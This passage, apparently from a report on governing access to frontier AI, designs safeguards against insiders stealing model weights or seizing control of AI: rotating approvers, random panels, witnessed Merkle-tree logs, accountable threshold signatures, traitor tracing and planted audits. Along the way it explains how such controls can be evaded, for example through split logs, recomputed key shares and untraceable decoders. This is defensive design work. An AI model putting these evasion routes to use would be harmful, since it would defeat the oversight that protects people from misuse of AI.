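Rotation can also deter people by exposing their work to a successor. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008), in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, studied a multinational bank in Argentina whose policy was to move loan officers to new borrowers after three years. The officers rated each borrower's risk every month, and a bad rating late in the relationship reflected poorly on the officer. Over the first two years, their ratings became more optimistic and less informative. At the end of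 the second year, after controlling for other banks' ratings, firms rated 2 on the five-point scale were no more likely to default than firms rated 1, the best rating. At the end of the third year, with rotation close, firms rated 2 were 28 percentage points more likely to default.

The officers had good reason to report bad news before a successor did. An officer who downgraded a borrower in the third year lost about 15 percent of the firms under their management, but the damage to the officer's career was two to four times larger if a successor revealed the problem. Ratings also became more accurate in the third year for borrowers who ended up keeping the same officer, so the expectation of a successor was enough to change behaviour.

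Rotation could deter approvers from granting improper requests if each successor had to review a sample of past approvals and received credit for finding problems. This works only if there is a successor with the power to report. It can discourage the small abuses that may precede a seizure of power, but an approver who expects the seizure to succeed has no reason to fear a successor's review.

France, Germany, Italy and the United States apply similar reasoning to accounting firms, whose partners must hand over a client's audit after a set time. In 2008, Hertzberg and colleagues knew of no empirical support for the idea that rotation improves incentives, so these laws had rested mainly on theory. Their own evidence comes from one bank, where rotation had no effect on the reporting of the oldest quarter of loan officers, whose reputations were presumably already settled.

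### Punjab National Bank and the unused transfer orders

India's Punjab National Bank had dual control and a three-year limit on postings, but neither stopped a fraud of about $2 billion, which the bank uncovered in January 2018. According to the bank and prosecutors, a deputy manager at a Mumbai branch issued false guarantees that let two jewellery groups borrow from banks abroad. His lawyer said he was not guilty, and the heads of both groups denied wrongdoing.

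The guarantees went over SWIFT, a network banks use to exchange payment messages. One employee should enter a message and another should approve it. Firstpost's *PNB fraud* (2018) cites court documents and bank executives indicating that the manager had passwords for both roles, as did a junior colleague in at least some instances. One senior executive explained that staff in busy branches did each other's work as a shortcut. As a result, the same person often entered and approved a message.

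The manager joined the branch's foreign exchange desk in April 2010 and stayed for seven years. The bank ordered his transfer three times, but nobody carried out the orders, according to the internal investigation described in Onmanorama's *Lapses at many levels of bank led to huge PNB fraud* (2018). In that time he authorised more than 1,200 fraudulent guarantees. The investigators also found that he had unlimited approval powers, although someone of his rank should have needed a senior colleague's consent for anything above 2.5 million rupees.

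Before the fraud, Punjab National Bank already had a policy of rotating staff but failed to enforce it. Its internal auditors were supposed to comment when staff stayed too long, but did not. The Wire's *RBI Spotted a Bunch of Leaky Holes at PNB* reports that India's central bank later criticised the bank's "laxity" over its rules on compulsory leave, transfers and rotation. After the fraud, the government told all state-owned banks to rotate staff as a policy, according to Jha's *Govt tells PSBs to integrate banking systems, rotate staff as a policy*.

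To avoid that failure, an approver's credentials should expire automatically on a fixed date, so that keeping someone in post requires a deliberate and visible act. But at the Mumbai branch, the first false guarantees date from March 2011, eleven months after the manager arrived, and even a strictly enforced three-year limit would have removed him only two years later. Drawing a new panel for each request is a stronger defence than short terms against a plot that needs only one corrupt approval.

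Compulsory absence exploits a different weakness, which is that some frauds need regular upkeep. Guarantees fall due and borrowers ask to renew them, so a stand-in would probably have come across some that were missing from the bank's books. The AI equivalent is a hidden project that runs many copies of a model and needs new approvals every week. An absence some months after a single theft of model weights will not reveal it, because the theft needs no upkeep.

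An approver who can still act from home during a compulsory absence has not handed over the work. The system should therefore suspend the approver's credentials for the whole absence, and the overseers should choose the stand-in. In his last weeks at the bank, the manager sent 22 emails from a personal account about large transactions, 18 of them around midnight.

### Replacing keys along with people

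Rotating approvers can make collusion easier if successors inherit the same key shares. Suppose five people each hold a different share of a key, and any three shares are enough to rebuild it. If each holder passes their share to a successor, who later passes it to another, fifteen people will have held a share. If they all kept copies, the number of trios able to rebuild the key will have risen from 10 to 270.

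The overseers can instead issue fresh shares of the same key that do not combine with the old ones, so a former member's share is useless alongside those of current members. But three former members who served at the same time and kept their shares can still rebuild the key. To shut them out, the overseers must create a new key, encrypt the weights again under it and destroy the files that the old key opens. The old key will still open any copies made beforehand, so even encrypted weights need protection from copying.

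Lin and colleagues describe another safeguard, in which each share sits inside a hardware module that decrypts only the current period's data. The system revokes and replaces the modules once a leak becomes public. Lin and colleagues warn that preventing keyholders from extracting their shares is not enough, because a keyholder can sell the whole module.

Random panels can be bypassed if every member of the pool holds a lasting share of the key to the weights. In a pool of twenty where any three shares rebuild the key, each of the 1,140 possible trios can ignore the draw and open the weights themselves. One remedy is to keep the key in secure hardware that acts only when three of the five people drawn for a request have signed it. This moves much of the trust to whoever can reprogram the hardware, so reprogramming should require the consent of a separate group.

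### The costs of rotation

NIST advises rotating approval duties, but frequent rotation is expensive. Abbink pointed out that each new official needs training and that people who cover more subjects may command higher salaries. For AI approvers, the loss of experienced judgment may matter more. Someone who has read two hundred requests to move model weights is more likely to notice when one makes no sense, so an inexperienced panel is easier to deceive. Experienced former approvers could advise panels without voting, though a corrupt adviser might then influence many panels.

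Rotation can also make people careless. Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020), in *Costs of Job Rotation*, accept that employees behave better when they expect a successor, but describe an opposite effect when work depends on information nobody can verify. If a loan goes bad after a handover, the bank cannot tell whether to blame the first officer or the second, so both can shirk. An approver's impression that a requester is trustworthy is similarly unverifiable. Approvers should therefore write down their reasons and the evidence they checked before they vote.

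Shorter terms mean that more people learn how the safeguards work. Over ten years, a pool of twenty approvers will admit a hundred people with two-year terms and forty with five-year terms. Some will leave for competitors or foreign employers, and a former approver can tell a plotter which checks are weak.

Each vacancy is also a chance to place an ally. If a chief executive can steer one appointment in five, they will have four allies among the twenty once the whole pool has turned over, as in the example above. Longer terms slow this down. Splitting the power of appointment helps more, because no single person can fill many seats, however often they fall vacant.

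Collusion is a particular risk in the last months of a term, when an approver has less future salary to lose and can accept a well-paid job afterwards as a disguised bribe. Penalties for collusion should therefore continue after the approver leaves. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues would already restrict custodians' later employment. Ending terms at an unpredictable date within a range would also make it harder to plan a corrupt approval for the final week. However, Hertzberg and colleagues found that rotation had the strongest effects when officers knew it was near, so an uncertain date might weaken approvers' fear of being exposed by a successor.

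Frequent replacement removes approvers who have learned the work, which is a reason to keep them in a large pool for fairly long, staggered terms and draw a new group for each request. The draw already separates most approvers who work together on one request before the next.

### Signs that selection has failed

The clearest sign of manipulated selection is the same people repeatedly serving on panels together. If five approvers are drawn fairly from twenty for each request, any two will share a panel once in nineteen requests on average, or between ten and eleven times in 200. Over those 200 requests, about one of the 190 possible pairs would share at least 20 panels through luck alone. The chance that even one pair would reach 25 is only about 1 percent, so overseers should investigate any pair that does. They should also examine votes, since a fair draw can still bring together two people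 who always consent when others refuse.

Replacements on a panel need the same attention. The port manager in Toamasina reassigned about 6 percent of declarations, officially to cover for absent inspectors. Chalendard and colleagues found that reassignment was more likely when the computer had first chosen an inspector without unusually close ties to the broker. A similar pattern in an approval body would be approvers who are out sick mainly when assigned to one engineer's requests.

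Good performance can hide collusion. The Toamasina inspectors most involved in the scheme collected more tax per declaration than their colleagues because they obtained the most valuable cargoes. The Mumbai branch also looked successful because its import and export business had grown by half in two years. An approver who handles many difficult requests quickly and without complaint may be excellent at the job, or a plotter may be steering those requests to them.

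Long service is a weaker signal but is easy to check. Tenure was the best predictor of which inspectors took part in the collusion in Toamasina, and newcomers were much less involved. The problem at Punjab National Bank would have come to light years earlier if someone outside the branch with the power to act had received a monthly list of approvers who had stayed past their terms, skipped a compulsory absence or kept an old key.

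Statistical tests of this sort need many decisions before they can separate collusion from luck. They may catch a group that practises on small requests, but conspirators who wait for one friendly panel and act only once will leave no pattern.

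## Recording approvals so that changes show

Overseers rely on records to spot rigged panels and overstayed terms, so a plotter who can edit those records can hide both. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) aim to detect such edits rather than prevent them, because prevention may be impossible when insiders have enough access to subvert the logging system.

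### From one hash to a tree of eight approvals

A hash function turns data of any length into a short code of fixed length, called a hash. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing even a comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different texts with the same hash under a modern function such as SHA-256. An overseer who keeps the hash of an approval can therefore hash the text again years later and compare the two to see whether anyone has altered it.

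A hash chain saves an overseer the tedium of keeping a separate hash for every approval. The hash of each new approval also covers the hash before it, so altering approval 3 changes every later hash, and an overseer who holds only the latest one will notice. But to confirm that approval 3 belongs to the chain, the overseer has to go through everything that came after it. Crosby and Wallach estimate that proving a randomly chosen event is in a log of 80 million takes up to 800 megabytes of data with a hash chain, compared with 3 kilobytes with a hash tree.

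The tree is a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until one remains. For eight approvals it looks like this, with H for the hash function and h1 for the hash of approval 1:

| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Single approvals | h1, h2, h3, h4, h5, h6, h7, h8 |
| Pairs | h12 = H(h1, h2), and likewise h34, h56, h78 |
| Fours | h1234 = H(h12, h34), and likewise h5678 |
| Root | H(h1234, h5678) |

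Suppose an approver wants proof that the log contains approval 6. The log keeper supplies h5, h78 and h1234. The approver computes h6 from their own copy of the approval, combines it with h5 to get h56, combines that with h78 to get h5678, and combines that with h1234. If the result equals the root, the log contains approval 6 exactly as it appears in the approver's copy. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log of a million approvals needs about 20 hashes.

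A second kind of proof shows that approvals have only been added to the log, not changed or removed. Suppose an overseer saved the root when the log held six approvals, which was H(h1234, h56). The log now holds eight, and the keeper supplies h1234, h56 and h78. The first two hashes must reproduce the saved root, and all three must reproduce the new one. If the keeper had altered approval 3 in between, h1234 would have changed, and neither its old value nor its new one would reproduce both roots. Both procedures follow *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021), which sets out the rules for public logs of website certificates.

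### Two versions of the same log

As Laurie and colleagues acknowledge, these proofs don't prevent a dishonest keeper from maintaining two logs and showing them to different people. For example, a chief executive who controls the keeper could give the machine that releases model weights a log whose eighth entry approves a release to an outside address, while giving the board's auditors a log whose eighth entry approves a routine test. Each log would have a valid root and grow properly, so each would pass every check described above. Someone would have to compare the two roots to discover the fraud.

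Witnesses make that comparison routine. A witness is an independent organisation that remembers the last root it signed for a log. When the keeper presents a new root, the witness asks for proof that the log has only grown since then, and signs if the proof holds. The machine that releases the weights accepts an entry only if enough witnesses have signed the root above it. According to Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, one witness can establish that a log has only grown, but it takes a quorum to establish that everyone sees the same log.

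The quorum has to be large enough that two rival versions of the log cannot both reach it with honest witnesses. If there are w witnesses and the machine requires q signatures, the two versions need 2q signatures between them, so at least 2q − w witnesses must sign both, which an honest witness never does. If the machine requires seven signatures from ten witnesses, a plotter has to corrupt at least four of them. If it requires only three, the plotter doesn't have to corrupt any, because the keeper can show one version to three witnesses and the other to three different ones. For that case, Valsorda proposes in *Building a Transparent Keyserver* that the people who read the log regularly demand signatures from at least eight of the ten witnesses, a group that must overlap with any three.

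Who runs the witnesses matters as much as how many there are. Valsorda's demonstration server requires signatures from two of three witnesses, but his organisation, Geomys, runs both the log and one of the witnesses. In principle, Geomys could get each outside witness to sign a different version of the log and add its own signature to both, giving each version the required two. An approval body should therefore not count the log keeper's own witness. It may find outside witnesses more easily than it expects, because a witness sees only hashes and the number of entries. Even a rival AI company could serve as a witness without learning what anyone had approved.

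The timing of the signatures also affects deterrence. Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015), in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*, have witnesses sign a statement before anyone acts on it, because an attacker could do harm before a later check. Someone who has stolen the signing key must then either corrupt the witnesses as well or show them the forged statement. Syta and colleagues argue that this deters attackers even if the witnesses check almost nothing, since a stolen key is less useful to someone who wants to use it in secret. In their tests, more than 8,000 witnesses signed a statement in under two seconds, so delay is no reason to skip this step for an act as rare as moving model weights.

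### What an entry must hold

An auditor, rather than the witnesses, judges the content of the entries and needs enough detail to tell an honest approval from a corrupt or mistaken one.

| Part | What the log should record |
|---|---|
| Request | The exact command, the files and destination it names, and who asked |
| Display | What each approver's screen showed at the moment of decision |
| Decision | Each panel member's signed consent or refusal, with the time |
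| Reason | Why the approver decided as they did, and what evidence they checked |
| Execution | The command that the machine then ran, signed by that machine |

The execution record comes later than the rest, and nobody can edit an old entry, so the machine adds the record as a new entry that refers back to the approval.

Some of this material is too sensitive to show every reader of the log, since a reason may describe a weakness in the developer's security. The log can hold a hash of the text while the overseers keep the text itself. Valsorda uses this method for the contents of his log and warns that if the text is short and guessable, such as an email address, an outsider can hash every likely candidate until one matches, so the keeper should add something secret to the text before hashing it. He also warns that the keeper must save the original before logging its hash, because nobody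 else can tell a lost original from one that somebody refuses to produce. An approval body should therefore have a firm rule that a missing original counts against whoever had charge of it.

The theft from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, shows why auditors must compare what approvers saw with what was carried out. In February 2025 hackers took about $1.5 billion in ether from a Bybit wallet that required several people to sign each transfer. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. The hackers had broken into the computer of a developer at Safe, the company whose software the signers used, and altered the web page where Bybit's staff reviewed transactions. The page showed a routine transfer between two of Bybit's own wallets, but the signers' devices signed an instruction that gave the hackers control of the wallet. The devices displayed that instruction in a form that people cannot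 easily read.

Every signature was genuine, and the blockchain executed exactly what the signers had signed, so a log of only signatures and executed commands would have shown no discrepancy. But the command differed from what the signers saw on their screens. The hackers tried to erase the evidence of this by restoring the clean web page about two minutes after the theft. Investigators recovered the altered code partly from copies that the signers' browsers had happened to keep.

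For AI, the equivalent would be a screen that describes a transfer of weights to a test cluster while the command sends them somewhere else. Comparing the two afterward would explain the theft but not undo it. Each approver should read the command on a separate device, using software from a different supplier that translates the raw command into plain words. The device then signs a hash of the command together with the description it displayed, and the machine that holds the weights rejects any command whose hash does not match the signed one. The stored description also helps distinguish approvers who were deceived from those who were corrupt, because it shows whether they saw an innocent request or the real command.

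### Signatures that hide the signers

A log that names the approvers needs signatures that identify them, and the usual threshold signature does not show who signed. Suppose the secret key is the number 7, and five keyholders receive the shares 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42. The shares are the values of the curve x² + 2x + 7 at x = 1 to 5, and the key is its value at x = 0. Three points fix a curve of this type, so any three keyholders can work out the key, but two cannot. (Real systems use enormous numbers and arithmetic that wraps around, and the keyholders combine partial signatures without ever writing the key down.) Any three keyholders produce the same signature as a single owner of the key would, so the signature does not show which of the ten possible trios approved.

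Boneh and Komlo, in *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability* (2022), call such signatures private. They suit a company that does not want to reveal which of its servers are running. For decisions by people, Boneh and Komlo describe accountable signatures. In their example, a bank transfer needs approval from three of five executives, and if the transfer proves fraudulent, the signature identifies the three who authorised it. In the simplest version, each person has their own key, and the final signature is the three individual signatures side by side. It gets longer as more signers are required, but this hardly matters when only three are needed.

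An approval body may still want to keep its approvers' names from outsiders, since a plotter could use them to decide whom to bribe. In Boneh and Komlo's hybrid scheme, the signers encrypt their accountable signature and attach a mathematical proof that it is valid. Anyone can check the proof, but only the holder of a tracing key can decrypt the names. A conspirator could make the signatures permanently anonymous by destroying that key, so the overseers should divide it among several people, none of them approvers.

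Accountability also has to last when signers are given new key shares. *Proactive Refresh for Accountable Threshold Signatures*, by Boneh, Partap and Rotem, describes signatures that still identify the signing quorum after the shares are replaced.

### Stolen shares as false evidence

Signatures record only what approvers do through the system, so they don't record keyholders selling their shares to an outsider. Finding a share in the buyer's possession does not show who sold it, because conspirators can calculate other people's shares. For example, if three keyholders have shares 10, 15 and 22, the gaps between their numbers are 5 and 7. On this kind of curve the gaps grow by a constant amount, here 2, so the next gaps are 9 and 11 and the remaining shares are 31 and 42. The three can then sell the shares of their two honest colleagues instead of their own.

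Yakira and colleagues faced this problem in their deposit scheme. They do not accept a keyholder's private data as evidence against that keyholder, because anyone who controlled the whole system could frame honest members and make the collusion even more profitable. Their escrow service confiscates every deposit except the reporter's because there is no way to identify the guilty members.

That solution does not carry over well to AI approvers. Some injustice is tolerable in an exchange of deposits among anonymous investors, but no court should imprison five people because three of them colluded and nobody knows which three. Honest people would also be foolish to serve as approvers on those terms. Without proof of individual guilt, courts cannot impose the severe penalties that deterrence depends on, and an accusation made for money becomes harder to refute.

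It is better to keep the shares of the weights key separate from the approvers' signing keys. If each approver's signing key is generated inside their own device, no quorum can calculate it from the others. The record can then be used to prove an approver's innocence as well as guilt. Stengele, Raiber and colleagues (2021), in *ETHTID*, apply the same principle to a council that jointly creates a key. Members exchange their data through a public record, which an honest member can use to answer a false accusation and which provides proof if a member sends false data. They add that no such system can prevent the members from talking in private.

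Someone can still steal an approver's signing key and use it to forge a consent. If approvers are notified through a separate channel of every consent logged in their name, they can dispute a forged one within hours. The notices also make it hard for an approver who received one and said nothing for months to claim later that a hacker gave the consent.

### Tracing a leaked decoder

Skilled conspirators would combine their shares into a program that decrypts whatever the buyer feeds it, instead of selling shares that could be recognised. Boneh, Partap and Rotem note in *Accountability for Misbehavior in Threshold Decryption via Threshold Traitor Tracing* (2024) that the sellers run no risk with existing systems, because such a program, or decoder, reveals nothing about who made it. In the earlier calculation, the chance of a penalty is then zero, so the exposure is zero however large the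 fine.

Their remedy is to mark the keys in advance. Each keyholder gets a codeword, a long string of 0s and 1s. Each position in the string has a left key and a right key. A keyholder receives a share of the left key if their codeword has a 0 at that position, and a share of the right key if it has a 1. Each encrypted message uses one position, chosen at random, and has a left half and a right half. Any quorum can decrypt it, whatever mixture of left and right shares its members hold.

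An investigator who obtains the decoder feeds it messages in which the right half is spoiled at one position. If all the conspirators held left shares at that position, they could not tell that the right half was spoiled, and their decoder works as usual. If the decoder fails, at least one of them held a right share. Repeating the test at each position gives the investigator a string that cannot differ from the conspirators' codewords where those codewords agree. For example, two conspirators with the codewords 00110 and 10100 agree on the second, third and fifth digits. If the codewords are long and carefully designed, the string leads to at least one conspirator, and the chance that it leads to an innocent keyholder is negligible.

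The method works better for a key that decrypts many messages than for one that protects a model's weights. Boneh and colleagues assume that a whistleblower hands over the decoder, and they concede that conspirators can evade tracing by keeping it and decrypting messages for the buyer on request. In their main application, a blockchain committee, buyers would distrust this service because the sellers would see each message first and could exploit it themselves. Buyers of model weights have less reason to worry about this, and they need only one decryption. If conspirators decrypt the weights themselves and deliver the files, they never hand over a decoder that could be traced.

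Even a successful trace usually identifies only one person. Boneh, Partap and Zhandry (2026), in *Catching Many Traitors in Threshold Traitor Tracing*, prove that under all existing techniques, identifying nearly the whole quorum requires encrypted messages whose size grows at least in proportion to the quorum, which is a greater burden for a committee of hundreds than for a panel of three. Identifying one person may be enough if an offer of leniency can persuade that person to name the others. But Lin and colleagues point out that a larger group can leak through the smallest quorum that works and share the proceeds, so that tracing never identifies the rest. The penalty on those few must then exceed the whole group's gain.

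The investigator also needs a secret tracing key. *Public Traceability in Threshold Decryption* (Canard, Papon and Phan, 2025) criticises the 2024 design for leaving the power to trace with a central authority. In an AI company, that authority might report to the chief executive under suspicion.

### Certificate Transparency

The best-tested public logs were developed after a breach in which the existing records proved unreliable. A website proves its identity to a browser with a certificate signed by one of several hundred certificate authorities, any of which can issue a certificate for any site. In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued hundreds of false certificates. One of them, for Google, was used to spy on Gmail users, most of them in Iran. Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated, found signs of tampering in DigiNotar's logs, which were stored on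 servers the intruder controlled, so the absence of a suspicious entry did not prove that nothing had happened. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it went bankrupt within weeks.

Under Certificate Transparency, certificate authorities submit new certificates to public logs built as Merkle trees. Each log returns a signed timestamp that commits its operator to including the certificate. Browsers can reject certificates that lack a timestamp, and Chrome has required timestamps for new certificates since 2018. Website owners can then search the logs for certificates they never requested. Laurie and colleagues state that the logs do not prevent false certificates and only allow interested parties to discover them.

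To save time, browsers generally accept a log's promise to record a certificate without checking that the log has done so. Syta and colleagues described in 2015 how an attacker with the keys of one certificate authority and two logs could exploit this to deceive chosen victims without leaving evidence in the public record. Valsorda's newer design has the user's software check a proof that the entry is in the log, along with the witnesses' signatures. A machine that guards model weights should do the same, since it handles few requests and an extra second for each would matter little.

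### The root key ceremonies

Another approach relies on people watching other people. The internet's domain name system, which translates names such as example.org into network addresses, has a master key whose signature is the basis for trusting its other keys. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the system, keeps the master key in tamper-resistant hardware at two sites, in California and Virginia, and uses it about four times a year in a formal ceremony.

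Each site has seven "crypto officers", volunteers from the internet community who do not work for ICANN, and the hardware signs only when at least three of them take part. The officers' smart cards stay in safe deposit boxes at the site. Each officer carries the key to their own box, while ICANN employees control the safes that hold the boxes and the hardware. A conspiracy therefore needs both outsiders and staff. Seven other volunteers hold shares of a backup key, and restoring it takes five of them. ICANN publishes a script for each ceremony and streams the event online. An internal witness notes every departure from the script, and outside auditors examine the records.

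ICANN relaxed the rules in April 2020, when the pandemic kept officers from travelling. Several officers sent ICANN their safe deposit keys, and its staff carried out the ceremony while the officers watched remotely. To avoid a repeat, the staff produced signatures for nine months instead of the usual three. This was a sensible response to an emergency, and the openness of the ceremony limited the risk, but several of the outsiders gave their consent that day by mailing their keys instead of attending. An approval body should decide in advance who may relax its quorum, and record in the log each time they do.

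Ceremonies would suit the rarest AI decisions, such as moving a leading model's weights to a new site, though the audience would have to be smaller. They would be impractical for everyday access. As with every other kind of observation, the people watching also cannot see a copy of the key being used elsewhere. Syta and colleagues proposed that the operators of the internet's top-level domains, more than a thousand of them, cosign whatever the root key signs. Software that required those signatures would reject anything signed only with a stolen copy of the key.

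### Unlogged acts and unread entries

A log cannot record actions that are never reported to it. Crosby and Wallach list unlogged activity, along with tampering, as something a malicious insider may attempt, and the customs declarations that bypassed the random draw in Madagascar are an example. The machine that holds the weights should therefore require a logged and witnessed approval as well as a recorded draw. Even then, an engineer who can read decrypted weights from a running computer can do so without an approval or a log entry.

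Log entries help only if somebody reads them, because a correctly maintained Merkle tree can still hold a plainly corrupt approval for years. Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* distinguishes checks on whether the log keeper is behaving correctly from the check of the entries for wrongdoing, and warns that people often do some of these checks and assume they have done them all.

Something like this happened to Cloudflare, an internet company that runs Certificate Transparency logs. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a certificate authority called Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a Cloudflare service, without permission. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) says the company learned of them from outside reports and found no evidence of abuse. iTnews' *Cert authority issued multiple rogue TLS credentials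 for Cloudflare DNS* quotes Cloudflare as admitting, "We failed three times." Its alerts did not cover certificates for numerical addresses, and its filters could not have picked out the bad certificates from the many it manages.

Eighteen months is far too long to detect a seizure of AI. Suppose that a plot passes the point of no return two days after the corrupt approval enters the log, and that only someone reading the log can stop it. If overseers read the log once a week, on a day the plotters cannot predict, they have a two in seven chance of reading the approval in time. If they recognise a corrupt approval half the time, they stop one plot in seven, and the penalty would have to be six times the prize to deter the plotters. Reading the log every day, or delaying every approved act by a week, would guarantee a reading in time and reduce the required penalty to the size of the prize.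 If each conspirator stands to gain $1 billion, a penalty that large is still out of reach, and any further reduction has to come from readers who are better at recognising corrupt approvals.

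## Auditing approvals and testing approvers

Overseers cannot study every log entry with equal care, so they have to decide which approvals to re-examine, how often, and whether to do it before or after the AI acts. Random checks afterward can deter small violations, but a request to copy a model's weights needs review before any copying begins.

### The audit rate that deters a small violation

Suppose a violation brings an approver a gain g if nobody audits it, while an audit cancels the gain and imposes a fine f. If overseers audit a share a of all approvals, chosen at random, the approver can expect

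(1 − a)g − af

This is zero or less when a is at least g/(g + f). This condition is the earlier inequality for conspirators with 1 − a in place of s, because here a violation succeeds whenever nobody audits it. If an approver could gain $10,000 by letting a friend use the company's computers, and dismissal would be as bad for them as losing $190,000, auditing 5 percent of approvals is enough to deter them.

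The formula assumes that auditors recognise every violation they examine. If they recognise only half, the audit rate must double to 10 percent. It also assumes that approvers cannot predict which approvals auditors will check. If auditors took every tenth approval, an approver could work out the next one by counting, so overseers should draw the sample after the votes. Frequent random audits also hide which audits began with a tip from a colleague.

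### One decisive approval

Low audit rates work best against people who offend repeatedly. If auditors check 10 percent of approvals, they have a 65 percent chance of checking at least one of ten bad ones (1 − 0.9^10). A plotter who needs only one approval faces a 10 percent chance of a check, and a check made after the weights have been taken off-site may be too late to punish anyone.

With a gain of $1 billion and a penalty as bad as losing $20 million, the formula gives an audit rate of 98 percent. Auditors would have to review almost every approval and recognise almost every corrupt one before the consequences became irreversible.

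Random audits can still catch a plot during its preparation. If the conspirators need five small improper approvals before the decisive one, an illustrative audit rate of 10 percent gives auditors a 41 percent chance of checking at least one of the five. Overseers can therefore audit minor acts at random and review all grave ones.

| Guarded act | Share to review | When to review |
|---|---|---|
| Copying weights to a new place | Every request | Before the copy, during a compulsory wait |
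| Changing what a model is trained to obey | Every request | Before training, and again before anyone uses the new model |
| Removing safeguards for a test | Every request from a new tester, 20 percent of repeat requests | Before a tester's first test, within days for repeats |
| Running many copies of a model | Every large run, 10 percent of small ones | Before a large run, within a week for small ones |

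The limit that separates large runs from small ones should apply to each project's total over a month. Otherwise a plotter could split one large run into fifty small ones.

### Waiting before the gravest acts

A compulsory wait delays an approved command for a fixed time, perhaps a week, while reviewers from outside the panel examine the request. The machine that guards the weights should start the wait when the witnesses sign the log entry, so that the wait never begins if a plotter hides the entry. Any change to the command should restart the wait.

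The act should go ahead only after the reviewers sign their agreement. If silence counted as consent, a plotter could succeed by distracting a reviewer or by filing the request just before a holiday. Any single reviewer should be able to stop the act, and a newly drawn panel can then decide whether to lift the stop.

Suppose that a reviewer recognises a corrupt approval 90 percent of the time. A plot then has a 10 percent chance of success with one reviewer, and a 1 percent chance with two whose mistakes are independent. If each conspirator stands to gain $1 billion, adding the second reviewer cuts the penalty needed to deter each one from $111 million to about $10 million. Dismissal, ruin and prison together could amount to that much.

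But the reviewers' mistakes may not be independent. If 5 percent of corrupt requests rest on a forgery good enough to fool anyone, the penalty has to be at least $53 million no matter how many people read the request. Reviewers should therefore check different things. For example, one could study the raw command while another calls the site that is supposed to receive the weights.

Waiting for approval is harmful in an emergency, as NIST warned about dual approval in general. A company can exempt actions that only reduce access, such as revoking a credential or halting a run, from approval. It should still require approval for switching off monitoring, because a plotter might want to do that first. Fire or flood is a poor reason for an exemption, because the company can store an encrypted copy of the weights at a second site beforehand.

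### Audits of village roads and town halls

Much corruption can remain even when officials know they will be audited. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, ran an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with government money. Auditors normally checked about 4 percent of such projects, but before construction began, officials in randomly chosen areas learned that auditors would definitely check theirs. Once the roads were finished, engineers dug samples out of them, estimated the actual cost of materials and labour, and compared it with the village's accounts. About 27.7 percent of the reported spending was missing in villages with the usual audit risk, and 19.2 percent in villages that expected an audit.

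Those levels depend on assumptions about how much sand and gravel builders lose without any theft, but the difference between the groups does not. Nearly a fifth of the money still disappeared when an audit was certain, probably because the audits seldom produced proof of a crime. The auditors found fault with 90 percent of the villages, mostly for procedural lapses such as missing receipts. Project officials who faced an audit also gave more jobs to their relatives, which the auditors did not examine. The audits had the most effect where the village head faced an election within two years and so had more to lose.

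Reviewers of AI approvals could make the same mistake by checking only that the paperwork is complete. A competent plotter will supply a reason, a project number and a list of evidence. Olken's engineers measured the theft by digging up the road. A reviewer likewise needs evidence the requester did not provide, such as the receiving site's own records.

Brazil's experience suggests that people respond to audits they have been through as well as to those they expect. From 2003 the federal government chose municipalities by public lottery and audited their use of federal money. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017) found that corruption was 8 percent lower in municipalities that had been audited before than in those facing their first audit. Where there were local media, each additional audited neighbour lowered a municipality's corruption by 7.5 percent,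 which suggests that mayors learned from one another's audits. In the researchers' model, the legal consequences of corruption explain 72 percent of the reduction.

A clear warning may have a stronger effect. Zamboni and Litschig (2018), in *Audit risk and rent extraction*, studied Brazilian municipalities whose yearly chance of being audited temporarily rose by about 20 percentage points. The share of procurement processes with evidence of corruption fell by about 15 percentage points.

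These programmes dealt with frequent, modest thefts by officials, which are still useful to audit after the event. Reducing the missing money by 30 percent, as in Indonesia, is a good result for a road programme, but reducing the chance of a seizure of AI by the same amount would leave most of the danger. The Brazilian mayors could learn from other people's punishment, but approvers will have few chances to do so because attempts should be very rare. For the same reason, auditors may never have seen a real plot, so they cannot know whether they would recognise one.

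### Planting violations

Overseers can create the missing cases themselves. Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, explains the idea with a restaurant owner, Ann, who pays Bob to compare the till with each night's bills. Bob can skip the count if Ann pays him a flat wage, and if she pays a bonus for reporting a mismatch, he can report one without counting. So on some nights Ann secretly takes money from the till. Bob then earns his wage on those nights only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none, so he has to count the money to know which to report.

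To test approvers, the overseers would plant forbidden requests among the genuine ones. Suppose that 5 percent of requests are plants, and that an approver values the effort of reading a request carefully at $100. Under a payment rule that Rahman derives, the approver receives $2,000 for reporting a planted request and about $105 for approving a genuine one. Someone who reads everything earns $200 per request on average, or $100 after subtracting the effort. Someone who approves everything unread also earns $100, as does someone who reports everything unread. Slightly higher payments would therefore make reading the best choice. If only 1 percent of requests were plants, the reward for reporting one would have to rise to $10,000.

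This rule treats every genuine request as sound, but some may not be. An approver should not lose money for refusing a suspicious genuine request, so a reviewer would have to judge such refusals on their merits.

Even without special pay, planted requests quickly expose an approver who consents to everything. An approver who sees 200 requests a year, each with a 2 percent chance of being a plant, has a 98 percent chance of receiving at least one plant that year. The tests also help honest approvers stay alert.

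Planted cases can also measure how often reviewers miss corrupt requests. If reviewers catch about 150 planted cases in a row, overseers can be 95 percent confident that the miss rate is below 2 percent. However, a skilled plotter's request may be harder to recognise than an overseer's imitation of one.

### False offers

A corrupt approver can pass all these tests by refusing every forbidden request except the one they have been bribed to approve. To find such an approver, the overseers have to stage a bribe themselves. Police forces have done this for decades. Rahman cites internal investigators in American police departments who set up fake gambling operations to see whether officers would try to sell them protection. New York also placed honest officers inside corrupt groups as informants, so nobody could be sure who would keep quiet.

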